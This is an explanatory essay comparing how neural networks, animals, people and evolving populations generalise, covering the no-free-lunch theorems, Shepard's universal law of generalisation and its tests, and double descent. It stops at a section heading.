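# Do AI systems, animals, people and evolution generalise by the same principles?

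## What generalisation is, and what a shared theory would have to explain

Generalisation is what a learner does with inputs or situations that were not in its training. A child who has met a few dogs calls a new one a dog, and an email filter sorts a message that nobody has sent before. In *Unifying principles of generalization*, a review of psychological theories, Wu, Meder and Schulz define the term as applying limited experience to novel situations. A "learner" can be any system that changes with experience, including animals, people, artificial neural networks (programs made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, change during training) and, by extension, evolving populations. Whether one theory could explain generalisation in all of them depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as one theory.

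### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Machine learning has the most exact definitions of generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The mangoes the shopper has already tasted are the training sample. A rule's training error is the share of those mangoes it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a newly drawn mango wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A rule that merely memorises past mangoes has no training error, but it may predict new ones no better than a coin toss.

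True risk has a definite value only if new mangoes come from a definite source. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account, assumes that past and future cases come independently from one fixed source, called a distribution. Test cases are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training cases, and out-of-distribution if they come from another, such as mangoes from a different country. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the same-source assumption is a substantial assumption about how uniform nature is.

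Novelty also comes in degrees. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) ranks it from new samples of the same population, through new populations, new contexts (cartoons instead of photographs) and new tasks, to problems that require an understanding of meaning. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether new samples come from the same population or a new one. Rohlfs tested twelve well-known image classifiers on the usual validation pictures and on a fresh set that other researchers had collected by the same procedure. Accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the fresh set. He attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models were too closely tuned to the familiar pictures. The fresh pictures may also have differed slightly in kind, which would make this a small case of out-of-distribution testing.

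### Why every learner needs a bias

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to know before breakfast whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good, and can check three yes-or-no features: temperature, colour and smell. Three such features give eight possible bowls. The taster has tried six, and all were bad. The two untried bowls have the same temperature and colour but differ in smell. Each may be good or bad, so there are four ways to label all eight bowls that fit the six results. We can now compare how two different guesses do against those four labellings.

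| Truth about the two untried bowls | Errors if the guess is "bad, bad" | Errors if the guess is "bad, good" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1 |
| bad, good | 1 | 0 |
| good, bad | 1 | 2 |
| good, good | 2 | 1 |

Both guesses make four errors in eight predictions, as do the two guesses not shown in the table. If the four possibilities are equally likely, no method of guessing does better than tossing a coin, and knowing how six bowls turned out doesn't help you predict the other two. "Bad, bad" seems sensible only if you already expect bowls of oatmeal to resemble one another.

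That expectation is an inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). A bias can exclude some rules entirely, as when a statistician considers only straight lines, or it can favour some rules while leaving the others possible. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the success of large networks depends on the second kind, in which a flexible learner has a mild preference for simple solutions.

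The no-free-lunch theorem extends the oatmeal case to problems of any finite size. Wolpert and Schaffer published the first versions in the 1990s. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and the learner knows the labels of *m* inputs. Then *k*^(*n*−*m*) complete labellings fit what it knows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that each label occurs at any given unseen input in exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these labellings, a share of 1/*k*. Averaged over all labellings with equal weight, every algorithm therefore mislabels a fraction (*k*−1)/*k* of the unseen inputs, the same error rate as random guessing (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*).

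The No Free Lunch theorem applies even to cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back part of the data, tests several methods on it and adopts the one that predicts best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that adopting the worst one would do just as well on average over all possible problems.

How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the equal weighting. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who applied it to the colour of the sky would, after a thousand years of blue, think green just as likely tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that equal weighting describes a universe in which learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept it. Wolpert replies that he never recommended it as a description of the world, and he warns that unequal weights do not by themselves favour any particular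 algorithm. In his formula, an algorithm's expected performance is the average of its results on all problems, weighted by each problem's probability. A learner therefore does well when its bias matches the problems it meets, and badly otherwise.

A weaker statement, which needs no weighting, is that every learner that works from data alone fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this statement but argue that its reach is limited, because many standard algorithms take both data and a model that the user picks for the problem. Theory can show that such an algorithm is good relative to that model.

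The theorem also doesn't rule out a learner that copes with nearly everything people care about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average have no pattern, whereas real datasets contain a great deal of regularity. They converted tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted correct labels better than random ones, even though the tables had no spatial structure to exploit.

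Experience or evolution can supply any given learner's bias, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that neither can be the original source of bias, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning task to which the theorem applies. They imagine a population in which each creature carries a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs, and survives a day only if its output equals that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every creature alive on day four has the right answer to those three. If the population began with every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on day four, which is no better than chance. To do better, the population must have started with a surplus of suitable functions. Ebtekar and colleagues think real chemistry provides this surplus, since molecules can arrange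 themselves into simple computing devices.

A good bias can still fail when the training cases are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen inputs, the binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. The first eight strings are all labelled 0, so a learner that sees only those and always adopts the simplest consistent rule will probably settle on "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. If it had seen a random selection, it would very likely have found the true rule.

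### Counterparts in networks, animals and populations

To compare such different learners, we have to decide which part of one corresponds to which part of another. The table shows the usual matching. Its last column follows work that treats natural selection as a learning process, such as *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) and *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017).

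| | Artificial network | Animal or person | Evolving population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | Connection weights | Connections between neurons, and the associations or concepts they support | Genes, including those that steer how bodies develop |
| Training data | Examples such as labelled pictures or text | The events of a lifetime | The environments of earlier generations |
| Learning process | Gradient descent: small weight changes that reduce error | Still in dispute; correction of prediction errors is one candidate | Variation and natural selection |
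| Test | Inputs outside the training set | A new stimulus or situation | An environment the lineage has not met |
| Where bias comes from | Architecture, starting weights, training method | Inherited brain structure and earlier learning | Which variants arise, and how development turns them into bodies |

The columns are not independent, because evolution, in the last column, produced the animals. A newborn animal therefore starts learning with the results of a very long history of selection, while a network starts from weights that hold almost no information about its task. Researchers don't agree on whether training a network corresponds to a childhood or to a childhood plus the evolution that preceded it, and comparisons of how much data networks and animals need depend on the answer. People also revise their biases as they learn. *Learning How to Generalize* models them as learning, domain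 by domain, which properties are worth generalising from.

### Four meanings of "a shared theory"

The claim that brains, machines and evolution generalise by the same principles can mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

The most modest version of the claim is that different learners, after the same training, treat new cases alike. To test this, researchers give the learners the same task and compare their errors as well as their scores, since two learners that are each right 90% of the time may get different cases wrong. Another way is to look at how a learner extrapolates. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) does this for foundation models, which are large models meant for reuse on many tasks. It applies a model to many small artificial datasets, all consistent with one hypothesis about how some world works, and checks whether the model's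 extrapolations fit that hypothesis.

A stronger claim is that one mathematical law describes them all, perhaps with a few constants that differ between species or machines. A good fit to existing data is weak evidence for this claim, because a flexible enough curve can fit anything. The law has to predict the shape of responses to stimuli that were not used to fit it, and do so better than rival equations.

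Neither of these claims establishes that the same internal process is at work in each learner. A person who flinches at an unfamiliar shape may have judged it similar to one that came with a shock, or may have failed to tell the two apart. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* makes the general point that researchers can identify the true mechanism only by excluding every other one that would produce the same behaviour. Recordings of neural activity help, as do interventions that disrupt a supposed mechanism and change generalisation in the way the theory predicts. For evolution, the argument has to be largely mathematical. *Evolutionary Connectionism* claims that selection on the way organisms develop is equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning. Sharing a learning process also does not guarantee the same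 generalisation, since two networks that both learn by gradient descent can generalise differently if their architectures differ.

Finally, the likeness may come from the world. Sharks and dolphins have similar outlines because water resists both of them in the same way, and learners of unrelated design might likewise converge because one solution works best in their environment. If so, changing the environment's regularities should change how all of them generalise, and learners of different designs should grow more alike the longer they train in the same environment. Goldblum and colleagues' results fit this claim, but engineers keep the architectures that work, so some of the match between networks and the world comes from that selection. Language may be another case. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply in a debate over language models and linguistics, cites a 2024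 experiment in which every "impossible" variant of English tested was harder for language models to learn than English itself. The reply concludes that the models' biases match real properties of human language. That match could reflect a bias that people share, or a pressure on any system that has to process long strings of words.

### Two opposed positions

Associationism is the view that minds learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations in response to experience. It lost support in the twentieth century to theories based on symbols and rules, partly because critics thought it too weak to explain language or reasoning. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, has vindicated a modest form of associationism.

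His main evidence is that seemingly unrelated systems use supervised learning, in which a system produces an answer, compares it with a target and changes its weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model the target is a missing word. An image generator learns to predict the noise added to a picture. A chess program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets. In each case the target comes from the training data or the system itself, so no human has to label anything. Animal psychology had already produced a similar rule. In the model of Pavlovian conditioning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, the animal adjusts how strongly it associates each cue with the outcome, according to the gap between what happened and what it expected from all the cues present. Rescorla later called a standard rule for training networks "virtually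 identical" to this one.

Rothschild says AI systems suggest this only if they are useful models of human learning, and he leaves that question to developmental psychology and neuroscience. He also grants that the successes depend partly on architectures that no associationist foresaw, and that people may well have inborn, domain-specific biases about number, space or the behaviour of other agents. These concessions matter more for generalisation than for learning in general. Error correction works on the training cases, and all four completions in the oatmeal example have zero error on those, so something else selects among them. A learning rule common to brains and networks would therefore be a real discovery, but it would not settle how either one treats a new case.

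*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, by Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), distinguishes three uses of the word "generalisation". It can mean the process of building general rules or concepts from examples, the product of that process, or the application of the product to new data. In the paper's account, people and statistical AI systems differ in all three. People tend to form sparse abstractions that they can recombine or carry to a new domain by analogy, while the AI systems form statistical patterns that fail when new data differ too much from the training data. The main mathematical theories assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and offer no general guarantees when they don't. Benjamin Paaßen, a co-author, says in Neuroscience News' *Why Humans Adapt Faster Than AI* that the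 word "means completely different things for AI and humans".

Two fields can use a word differently while studying the same thing, and the history in the paper gives some reason to suspect that this is partly the case here. The paper pairs the psychological theory that people sort objects by their likeness to a typical example with nearest-neighbour algorithms, which classify a new item by the known items closest to it. It also notes that cognitive scientists first proposed multilayer networks. The claim that machines fail far from their training data, by contrast, is empirical. It describes systems as of 2024, and the paper already acknowledges that language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

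Rothschild writes about how learners change, while Ilievski and colleagues write mostly about what learners end up with, so they disagree less than they seem to. They do conflict over whether the first determines the second. Ilievski and colleagues infer that different learning processes produce different results. Rothschild thinks that slow, associative training has already produced systems whose handling of new problems looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning. If he is right, knowing how a learner was built is of little help in predicting how it will generalise, and we have to measure what each learner does with new cases.

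## A proposed universal law: responses weaken with distance

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a single equation for generalisation in all intelligent creatures, on any planet. It covers very simple cases, such as a bird that eats a poisonous butterfly and later meets another that looks slightly different. Under Shepard's law, the probability that the bird treats the second butterfly like the first falls exponentially with the distance between them, so each additional unit of distance reduces the probability by the same proportion. Distance here means how different the two butterflies seem to the bird, and measuring this is the main difficulty in testing the law.

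### From physical units to psychological space

Experimenters had long plotted generalisation gradients, curves showing how a learned response weakens as the stimulus changes. They might train a pigeon to peck at a light of one colour, then vary the colour and count the pecks. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, write that earlier searches for a common rule had failed because researchers described stimuli by their physical properties. Wavelength, for example, is a poor guide to how alike two colours look, because people see some likeness between violet and deep red, which lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

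Shepard used the learner's own responses to work out a psychological space, a map on which distance stands for how different two stimuli are to that learner. The usual data come from identification experiments, in which each stimulus has its own correct response and the researcher counts the mix-ups. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that stimulus *j* draws the response that belongs to stimulus *i*, the strength of generalisation between the two is

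*g*ᵢⱼ = √( *p*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼᵢ / *p*ᵢᵢ *p*ⱼⱼ ).

Suppose a listener names each of two tones correctly 80% of the time and mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. Then *g* is √(0.01/0.64), or 0.125.

A procedure called non-metric multidimensional scaling then places the stimuli as points in a space of few dimensions, so that pairs with stronger generalisation lie closer together. This placement guarantees that generalisation falls with distance on the finished map. But because the procedure uses only the rank order of the pairs, it doesn't determine whether the fall is straight, exponential or some other shape. Twenty stimuli make 190 pairs, and a two-dimensional map has only 40 coordinates to adjust, so the ranks leave little freedom in where the points can go.

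When Shepard plotted *g* against distance on such maps, the curves were close to exponential. *The generalized universal law of generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) lists some of the data that fit: confusions between speech sounds, judgements of the sizes of circles, and responses to colours by both people and pigeons. Morse code signals showed the same pattern.

### Why the curve should be exponential

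Shepard explained the law by assuming that each kind of object occupies a connected region of psychological space, which he called a consequential region. Members of a kind tend to share important properties, such as being poisonous. After one bad butterfly, the bird knows that the poisonous region covers that butterfly's position, but not how far the region extends in each direction, so it has to estimate the probability that the region also covers the new butterfly.

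In one dimension, a region is an interval. An interval of length 4 that covers the trained stimulus at position 0 could have its left end anywhere between −4 and 0, and with no further information every position is equally likely. It also covers a stimulus at position 2 only if its left end is between −2 and 0, which has a probability of one half. In general, an interval of length *s* that covers the trained stimulus also covers one at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*.

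The bird doesn't know *s*, so it has to average over the possible sizes. If it knows nothing except roughly how large regions tend to be, the least committed assumption (the one with "maximum entropy") is that the probability of a size falls exponentially as the size grows. But a large region is more likely than a small one to cover any given point. Learning that the region covers the trained stimulus therefore multiplies the weight of each size by *s*, and the density becomes *k*²*s* exp(−*ks*), where *k* is a constant and the mean size is 2/*k*. The average is

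*g*(*d*) = ∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) *k*²*s* exp(−*ks*) d*s*, for *s* from *d* to infinity

= *k*² ∫ (*s* − *d*) exp(−*ks*) d*s*, over the same range

= exp(−*kd*) × *k*² ∫ *u* exp(−*ku*) d*u*, for *u* = *s* − *d* from 0 to infinity

= exp(−*kd*),

because the last integral equals 1/*k*². With *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, the probability is exp(−1), or about 0.37. Doubling the distance to 4 gives about 0.14, which is 0.37 squared.

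Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, note that the result depends very little on the probabilities assumed for different region sizes. The table compares three assumptions about the size of the region that covers the trained stimulus, each with a mean of 4.

| Distance | Sizes spread as in the derivation | Sizes 2 and 6, equally probable | Size known to be 4 |
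|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the bird knows the size exactly, the gradient is a straight line, but even two possible sizes make it roughly exponential. On this account, the curve comes from uncertainty about how far a kind extends.

Shepard and Kannappan also built a small network that behaves as the theory requires without calculating any probabilities. Its 20 input units stand for 20 stimuli in a row, such as tones of rising pitch. Each input activates hidden units above it, and the higher units respond to wider ranges of inputs, so each hidden unit represents one possible region. A reward strengthens the connections from all the active units to the response. A new tone then triggers the response to the extent that it activates the same hidden units. After the network was trained on one tone, its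 response fell off exponentially on either side. When a neighbouring tone went unrewarded, the response dropped sharply between the two. The network shows that simple parts can implement the theory, but Shepard and Kannappan had set the connections to weaken exponentially from one layer to the next, so it doesn't show that a network would develop this arrangement unaided.

### Other derivations

Later theorists reached the same curve, or one close to it, from quite different assumptions.

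Shepard's original law covers only a single example. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his idea of inference over possible regions to several examples. In their Bayesian version, which Wu and colleagues summarise, the learner holds a set of hypotheses about where a category's boundaries lie, gives each a probability, and accepts a new item to the extent that the probable hypotheses include it. They also added the size principle, by which a narrow hypothesis that contains all the examples explains them better than a wide one, if the examples are random members of the category. Suppose one interval has length 10, another has length 40, and both seem equally likely at first. One example inside both makes the narrow interval four times as probable as the wide one, and three such examples make it 64 times as probable. Generalisation beyond the examples should therefore shrink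 as more of them fall within the same range.

Chater and Vitányi wanted a version of the law for things that don't fit naturally on a map, such as sentences, stories or court cases. They define the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns the representation of each into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at almost every point, but they are very close by this measure because a short instruction swaps black and white. The link to the exponential comes from coding theory, in which an efficient code gives an outcome of probability *p* a description about log₂(1/*p*) bits long. An outcome with a three-bit description thus has a probability of about 1/8, and each extra bit roughly halves the probability. Chater and Vitányi prove that, for randomly chosen items, the law holds with a probability that approaches one, provided that some program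 could compute the response probabilities. No program can compute the distance for every pair of items, and they present their result as an idealisation, like the simplified models used in physics and economics.

*Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims, 2018) starts from the fact that a perceptual system can transmit only so much information. It will therefore make errors, and a good system rarely makes serious ones. In the best possible system, according to rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, the probability of perceiving stimulus *x* as *y* is proportional to how often the system reports *y* overall, times exp(*sL*), where *L* measures how serious that error is and *s* is a negative number that depends on the system's capacity. When these probabilities are put into Shepard's formula for *g*, the overall frequencies cancel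 and only the exponential term remains. If *L* equals the distance between *x* and *y* in psychological space, the result is exactly Shepard's law. *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-offs* (2026) continues this work and also treats confusions as signs of a trade-off between information and accuracy.

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that none of this machinery is necessary. Whether we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit should make no difference to how an animal generalises, and he thinks the same applies to any reasonable scale of perceived difference. He therefore requires that adding a constant to every distance only multiplies the response curve by a constant. The response must then fall by the same proportion from distance 1 to 2 as from 5 to 6, and only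 an exponential curve has this property. If the distance is a sum of squares over several underlying dimensions and none of them is special, the same reasoning gives a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve.

Frank also proves the converse, that an exponential curve always satisfies his condition. The condition and the law are therefore equivalent, so the explanation is only as good as the reason for believing the condition. The thermometer example gives a weak reason, because a straight-line gradient also still holds after a change of units if we rewrite its formula to match. A scale of perceived difference also has a natural zero, where the two stimuli are identical, and Celsius does not.

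### What the law implies about mechanism

If so many premises lead to the same curve, finding it in a new species or machine is weak evidence about what produces it. Frank draws this conclusion too. He thinks that almost certainly no single mechanism could explain such a widespread pattern, and that the extra assumptions in other theories aren't needed to explain its general shape.

He grants, however, that extra assumptions yield more precise, testable predictions. Sims derived three from efficient coding. The steepness of the gradient depends on how much information gets through, so he could predict how it would change in a classic experiment in which people identified consonants through six levels of noise. The measured slopes closely matched his prediction. In another experiment, people identified the loudness of tones to earn points that they could exchange for money. The penalties that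 Sims inferred from their errors were symmetric when the actual penalties were equal, and asymmetric when overestimates were penalised more than underestimates. Shepard's theory did not account for this effect of payoffs.

His third test used the JPEG method of compressing photographs, which discards some detail and so "confuses" one pixel value with another. Generalisation between pixel values fell roughly exponentially with the error measure that JPEG is designed to keep small. A compression program has no beliefs about natural kinds, so at least one system follows the law for reasons other than Shepard's. The test is also unusually clean, because anyone can read the distances from the algorithm. Sims also closely fitted nine human data sets, including tastes, colours and musical timbres. Those fits are weaker evidence, because he estimated the error measure from the same confusions he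 then used to test the theory.

The underlying disagreement is about what generalisation is. Sims treats it as a by-product of imperfect perception, whereas Shepard had in mind a creature that can tell two stimuli apart and must decide whether they have the same consequence. The distinction matters because many identification experiments produced Gaussian curves instead of exponential ones. Chater and Vitányi report that Shepard attributed the confusions in those experiments to sensory noise, and said his law applies only when the subject can readily tell the stimuli apart. He may well be right, since random measurement errors usually follow a Gaussian curve. But this restriction makes the law harder to refute, unless researchers establish before an experiment which kind of confusion they are measuring.

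### Tests on bees, people and vision models

Bees are a good test of universality because their last common ancestor with people lived more than half a billion years ago. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's universal law supported by honeybees in spatial generalization*, studied bees that had learned to find sugar water at a place near a landmark. He offered them containers at other places and measured how readily they responded. Responses fell off exponentially with changes in either the distance from the landmark or the direction to it. Cheng derived his scales of distance from theory rather than from the bees' responses, so the curve could have had a different shape. A later chapter, *Testing mathematical laws of behavior in the honey bee*, reports that the prediction held in several studies.

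Most tests on people used ten or twenty simple stimuli, such as tones or coloured patches. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used photographs instead, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They combined 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were with 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people in the United States. The new judgements measured generalisation directly. For example, people were asked how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain (made-up) enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The researchers then used scaling to build a four-dimensional map from each set of judgements, and plotted the judgements against distance on the map. The table shows how much of the variation between pairs of pictures each of two kinds of curve explained.

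| Judgement | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 85.4% | 78.4% |
| Similarity | Fruits | 57.5% | 44.1% |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 64.5% | 50.9% |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 32.0% | 30.1% |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 20.2% | 18.4% |

For similarity, the exponential clearly fits better than a straight line, and a much more flexible curve barely improved on it. For the enzyme question, which is closer to what Shepard meant, the exponential explains only about two percentage points more of the variation than a straight line does. Much of the unexplained variation is noise. When the researchers split the vegetable judgements at random into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19, so no curve could have predicted them well. Averaging pairs that lie at similar distances removes most of this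 noise, and the similarity curve for animals then explains 99.4% of the variation. The law seems to describe the average trend well, but it predicts particular pairs of vegetables poorly. Both axes of every plot also came from human judgements, as they had in Shepard's work.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a neural network, because they can read its internal representations directly. In an early attempt, Rustom and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 3,019 pictures of camouflaged and clearly visible animals. They expected the network's response for a category to weaken with distance from the category's centre. When they used the ordinary average as the centre, the response rose with distance for some animals. It fell steadily only after they searched for a centre that would make it fall, so the result is weak support for the law.

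Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025), in *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, tested 26 vision models of varied design and training. They used six sets of 120 photographs, including the three above, and calculated the distance between two photographs from the activity in each model's final hidden layer. As this distance grew, human similarity ratings fell steeply and then levelled off. A Gaussian curve fitted best, explaining 85.6% of the variation after averaging. The models' distances also accounted for 87.1% of the variation in distances on maps built from human judgements, compared with 8% for a simple comparison of pixels.

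This is good evidence that the models and people arrange pictures in similar ways. It is only indirect evidence about how the models generalise, because the similarity scores on the vertical axis still came from people. Nobody taught a model something new about one picture and measured how far it extended that to other pictures. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, a companion paper on 24 models by Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, also found that pictures people consider very similar, such as two photographs of giraffes, were consistently further apart in the models than they should be. An exponential has a sharp peak at zero distance while a Gaussian has a rounded top, so very similar pairs are the ones needed to tell the two curves apart. These studies count either curve as confirmation, so they test a looser law than the one Shepard derived.

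### Similarity and rules

Shepard's law describes generalisation by similarity, but people also generalise by rules. Someone who hears that 10, 40 and 90 belong to a set of numbers will probably guess that 70 belongs and 41 doesn't, although 41 is much closer to one of the examples.

Psychologists argued for decades over whether rules or similarity is more basic. On the rule view, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a person who knows what a sandwich is has a definition such as "food flattened between two pieces of bread". Rules apply immediately to new cases and can be combined into more complex rules. But they fail on odd cases, such as an open-faced sandwich, and they are hard to learn because there are infinitely many to consider. On the similarity view, the person compares a new item with remembered sandwiches or with a typical one. This is easy to compute and handles odd cases better.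 But any two things are alike in countless respects, so the theory explains little until someone specifies which respects count.

Wu and colleagues consider the dispute largely settled in favour of hybrids, of which the Bayesian theory is the leading example. In that theory, each hypothesis is a rule with a sharp boundary. When many rules remain possible, averaging over them produces a smooth gradient that looks like generalisation by similarity, as in Shepard's derivation, but when the evidence singles out one rule, generalisation stops abruptly at that rule's boundary. In the number example, "multiples of ten up to 100" has 10 members and "any number up to 100" has 100. By the size principle, three examples that fit both hypotheses make the first a thousand times more probable than the second, if the two were equally probable beforehand.

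Similar hybrids exist for learning quantities, such as how much you will enjoy a dish given how spicy it is. A rule theorist would fit a line or simple curve to your past meals, while a similarity theorist would give the most weight to meals of nearly the same spiciness. Gaussian process regression combines the two approaches. It assigns probabilities to whole curves, based on a measure of similarity that determines how closely the values at two points should agree. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

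These models explain how a learner moves between gradual and rule-like generalisation, given a list of hypotheses, but they don't explain where the list comes from. A learner that had never considered multiples of ten would not discover them by the size principle, so the problem of inductive bias remains.

### The trade-off between generalising and telling things apart

Shepard's law also doesn't specify how steep the gradient is. A shallow gradient lets a learner use what it knows about one thing for many others, but makes those things harder to keep separate. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of one ability a system must give up to gain more of the other.

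They imagine a system that sees two items and then a third, called the probe. In the similarity task, it must choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the system must say which. It chooses each item with a probability proportional to that item's similarity to the probe. If it could compute similarities with perfect precision, it would score nearly perfectly on both tasks when similarity fell exponentially and very steeply with distance. Real systems have limited precision, so they can't register very faint similarities. In the simplest version of the model, similarity is therefore 1 within a certain distance and 0 beyond it.

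Let *b* be the share of all stimuli that fall within range of any given one. In the identification task, the wrong item is also within range with probability *b*, and the system then guesses between the two, so its chance of success is 1 − *b*/2. In the similarity task, the system chooses correctly when exactly one item is in range, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise it guesses, so its overall chance of success is ½ + *b*(1 − *b*).

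| Share of stimuli within range (*b*) | Success at similarity | Success at identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

As *b* increases to 0.5, similarity judgement improves but identification gets worse. Above 0.5, both get worse. The same figures apply to any stimuli, such as colours or positions, as long as they are spread evenly. Similarity judgements get worse when some regions are more crowded than others.

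Accuracy in identifying an item falls quickly as the number of items grows. With *n* items, the chance of correct identification is (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ)/(*nb*), which is close to 1/(*nb*) for large *n*. A system with *b* = 0.5, the best setting for judging similarity between two items, identifies the right one of ten only about 20% of the time. With *b* = 0.1, it would be right about 65% of the time. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why both people and large vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, do badly at simple tasks involving several objects, such as judging how many there are.

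The exact figures depend on the all-or-nothing similarity function, which no real system has. But when Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network on the tasks without building in any limit on its range, a limit emerged during training. The network's scores closely followed the theoretical curve for similarity that declines linearly. They found the same kind of limit in a larger image network and in current vision-language models.

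## Why flexible learners do not just memorise

Classical statisticians dealt with the problem of inductive bias by keeping learners small. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and may be too rigid to follow the real trend in a scatter of points. A curve with as many parameters as points can pass through every point, including those displaced by measurement error, and may swing wildly between them. This is called overfitting. The usual advice was to choose a medium-sized model, flexible enough to fit the trend but not the errors.

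People often ignore this advice when they build neural networks, and the networks still succeed. Many have far more parameters than training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels, which they could do only by memorising. Yet networks of the same design classify new photographs well when trained on the correct labels. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

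### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how error on new data changes as a model grows, and called the curve double descent. Error first falls, because each added parameter helps the model capture the real pattern in the data. It then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold it falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Wilson traces the same curve to work by the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

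The peak occurs because only one setting of the model fits the training data at the threshold. Suppose the true value of some quantity is always 0, and measurements at positions 1 and 1.1 give 0 and 0.2. Only one straight line fits both, and at position 3 it predicts 4, an error twenty times larger than the measurement error. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026), which applies double descent to gene networks, cites two analyses that fit this example. According to one, a model at the threshold has no spare capacity to separate signal from noise. According to the other, the peak occurs only if new inputs differ from the training inputs in directions where the training inputs hardly varied.

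For a simple linear model, mathematicians can calculate the effect exactly. Let the model predict pure noise of variance 1 from *d* features, which are independent random numbers with a standard normal distribution, and let it learn from *n* examples. The best prediction is always 0, so all its avoidable error comes from fitting noise. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, the model takes the smallest, as gradient descent does in linear models when it starts from zero. The expected avoidable squared error is *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *d* is less than *n* − 1, and *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) when *d* is greater than *n* + 1. With 21 examples, this gives:

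| Features | Avoidable error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 3 |
| 19 | 19 |
| 23 | 21 |
| 32 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 232 | 0.1 |

The error in the table has no first descent because there is no real pattern to learn. This error equals the sum of the squared weights, which agrees with the explanation in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) that the peak comes from weights growing very large near the threshold. The same formulas show that more data can increase the error. With 30 features, 10 examples give an avoidable error of about 0.5, while 28 examples give an error of 28. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect.

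### When the peak appears

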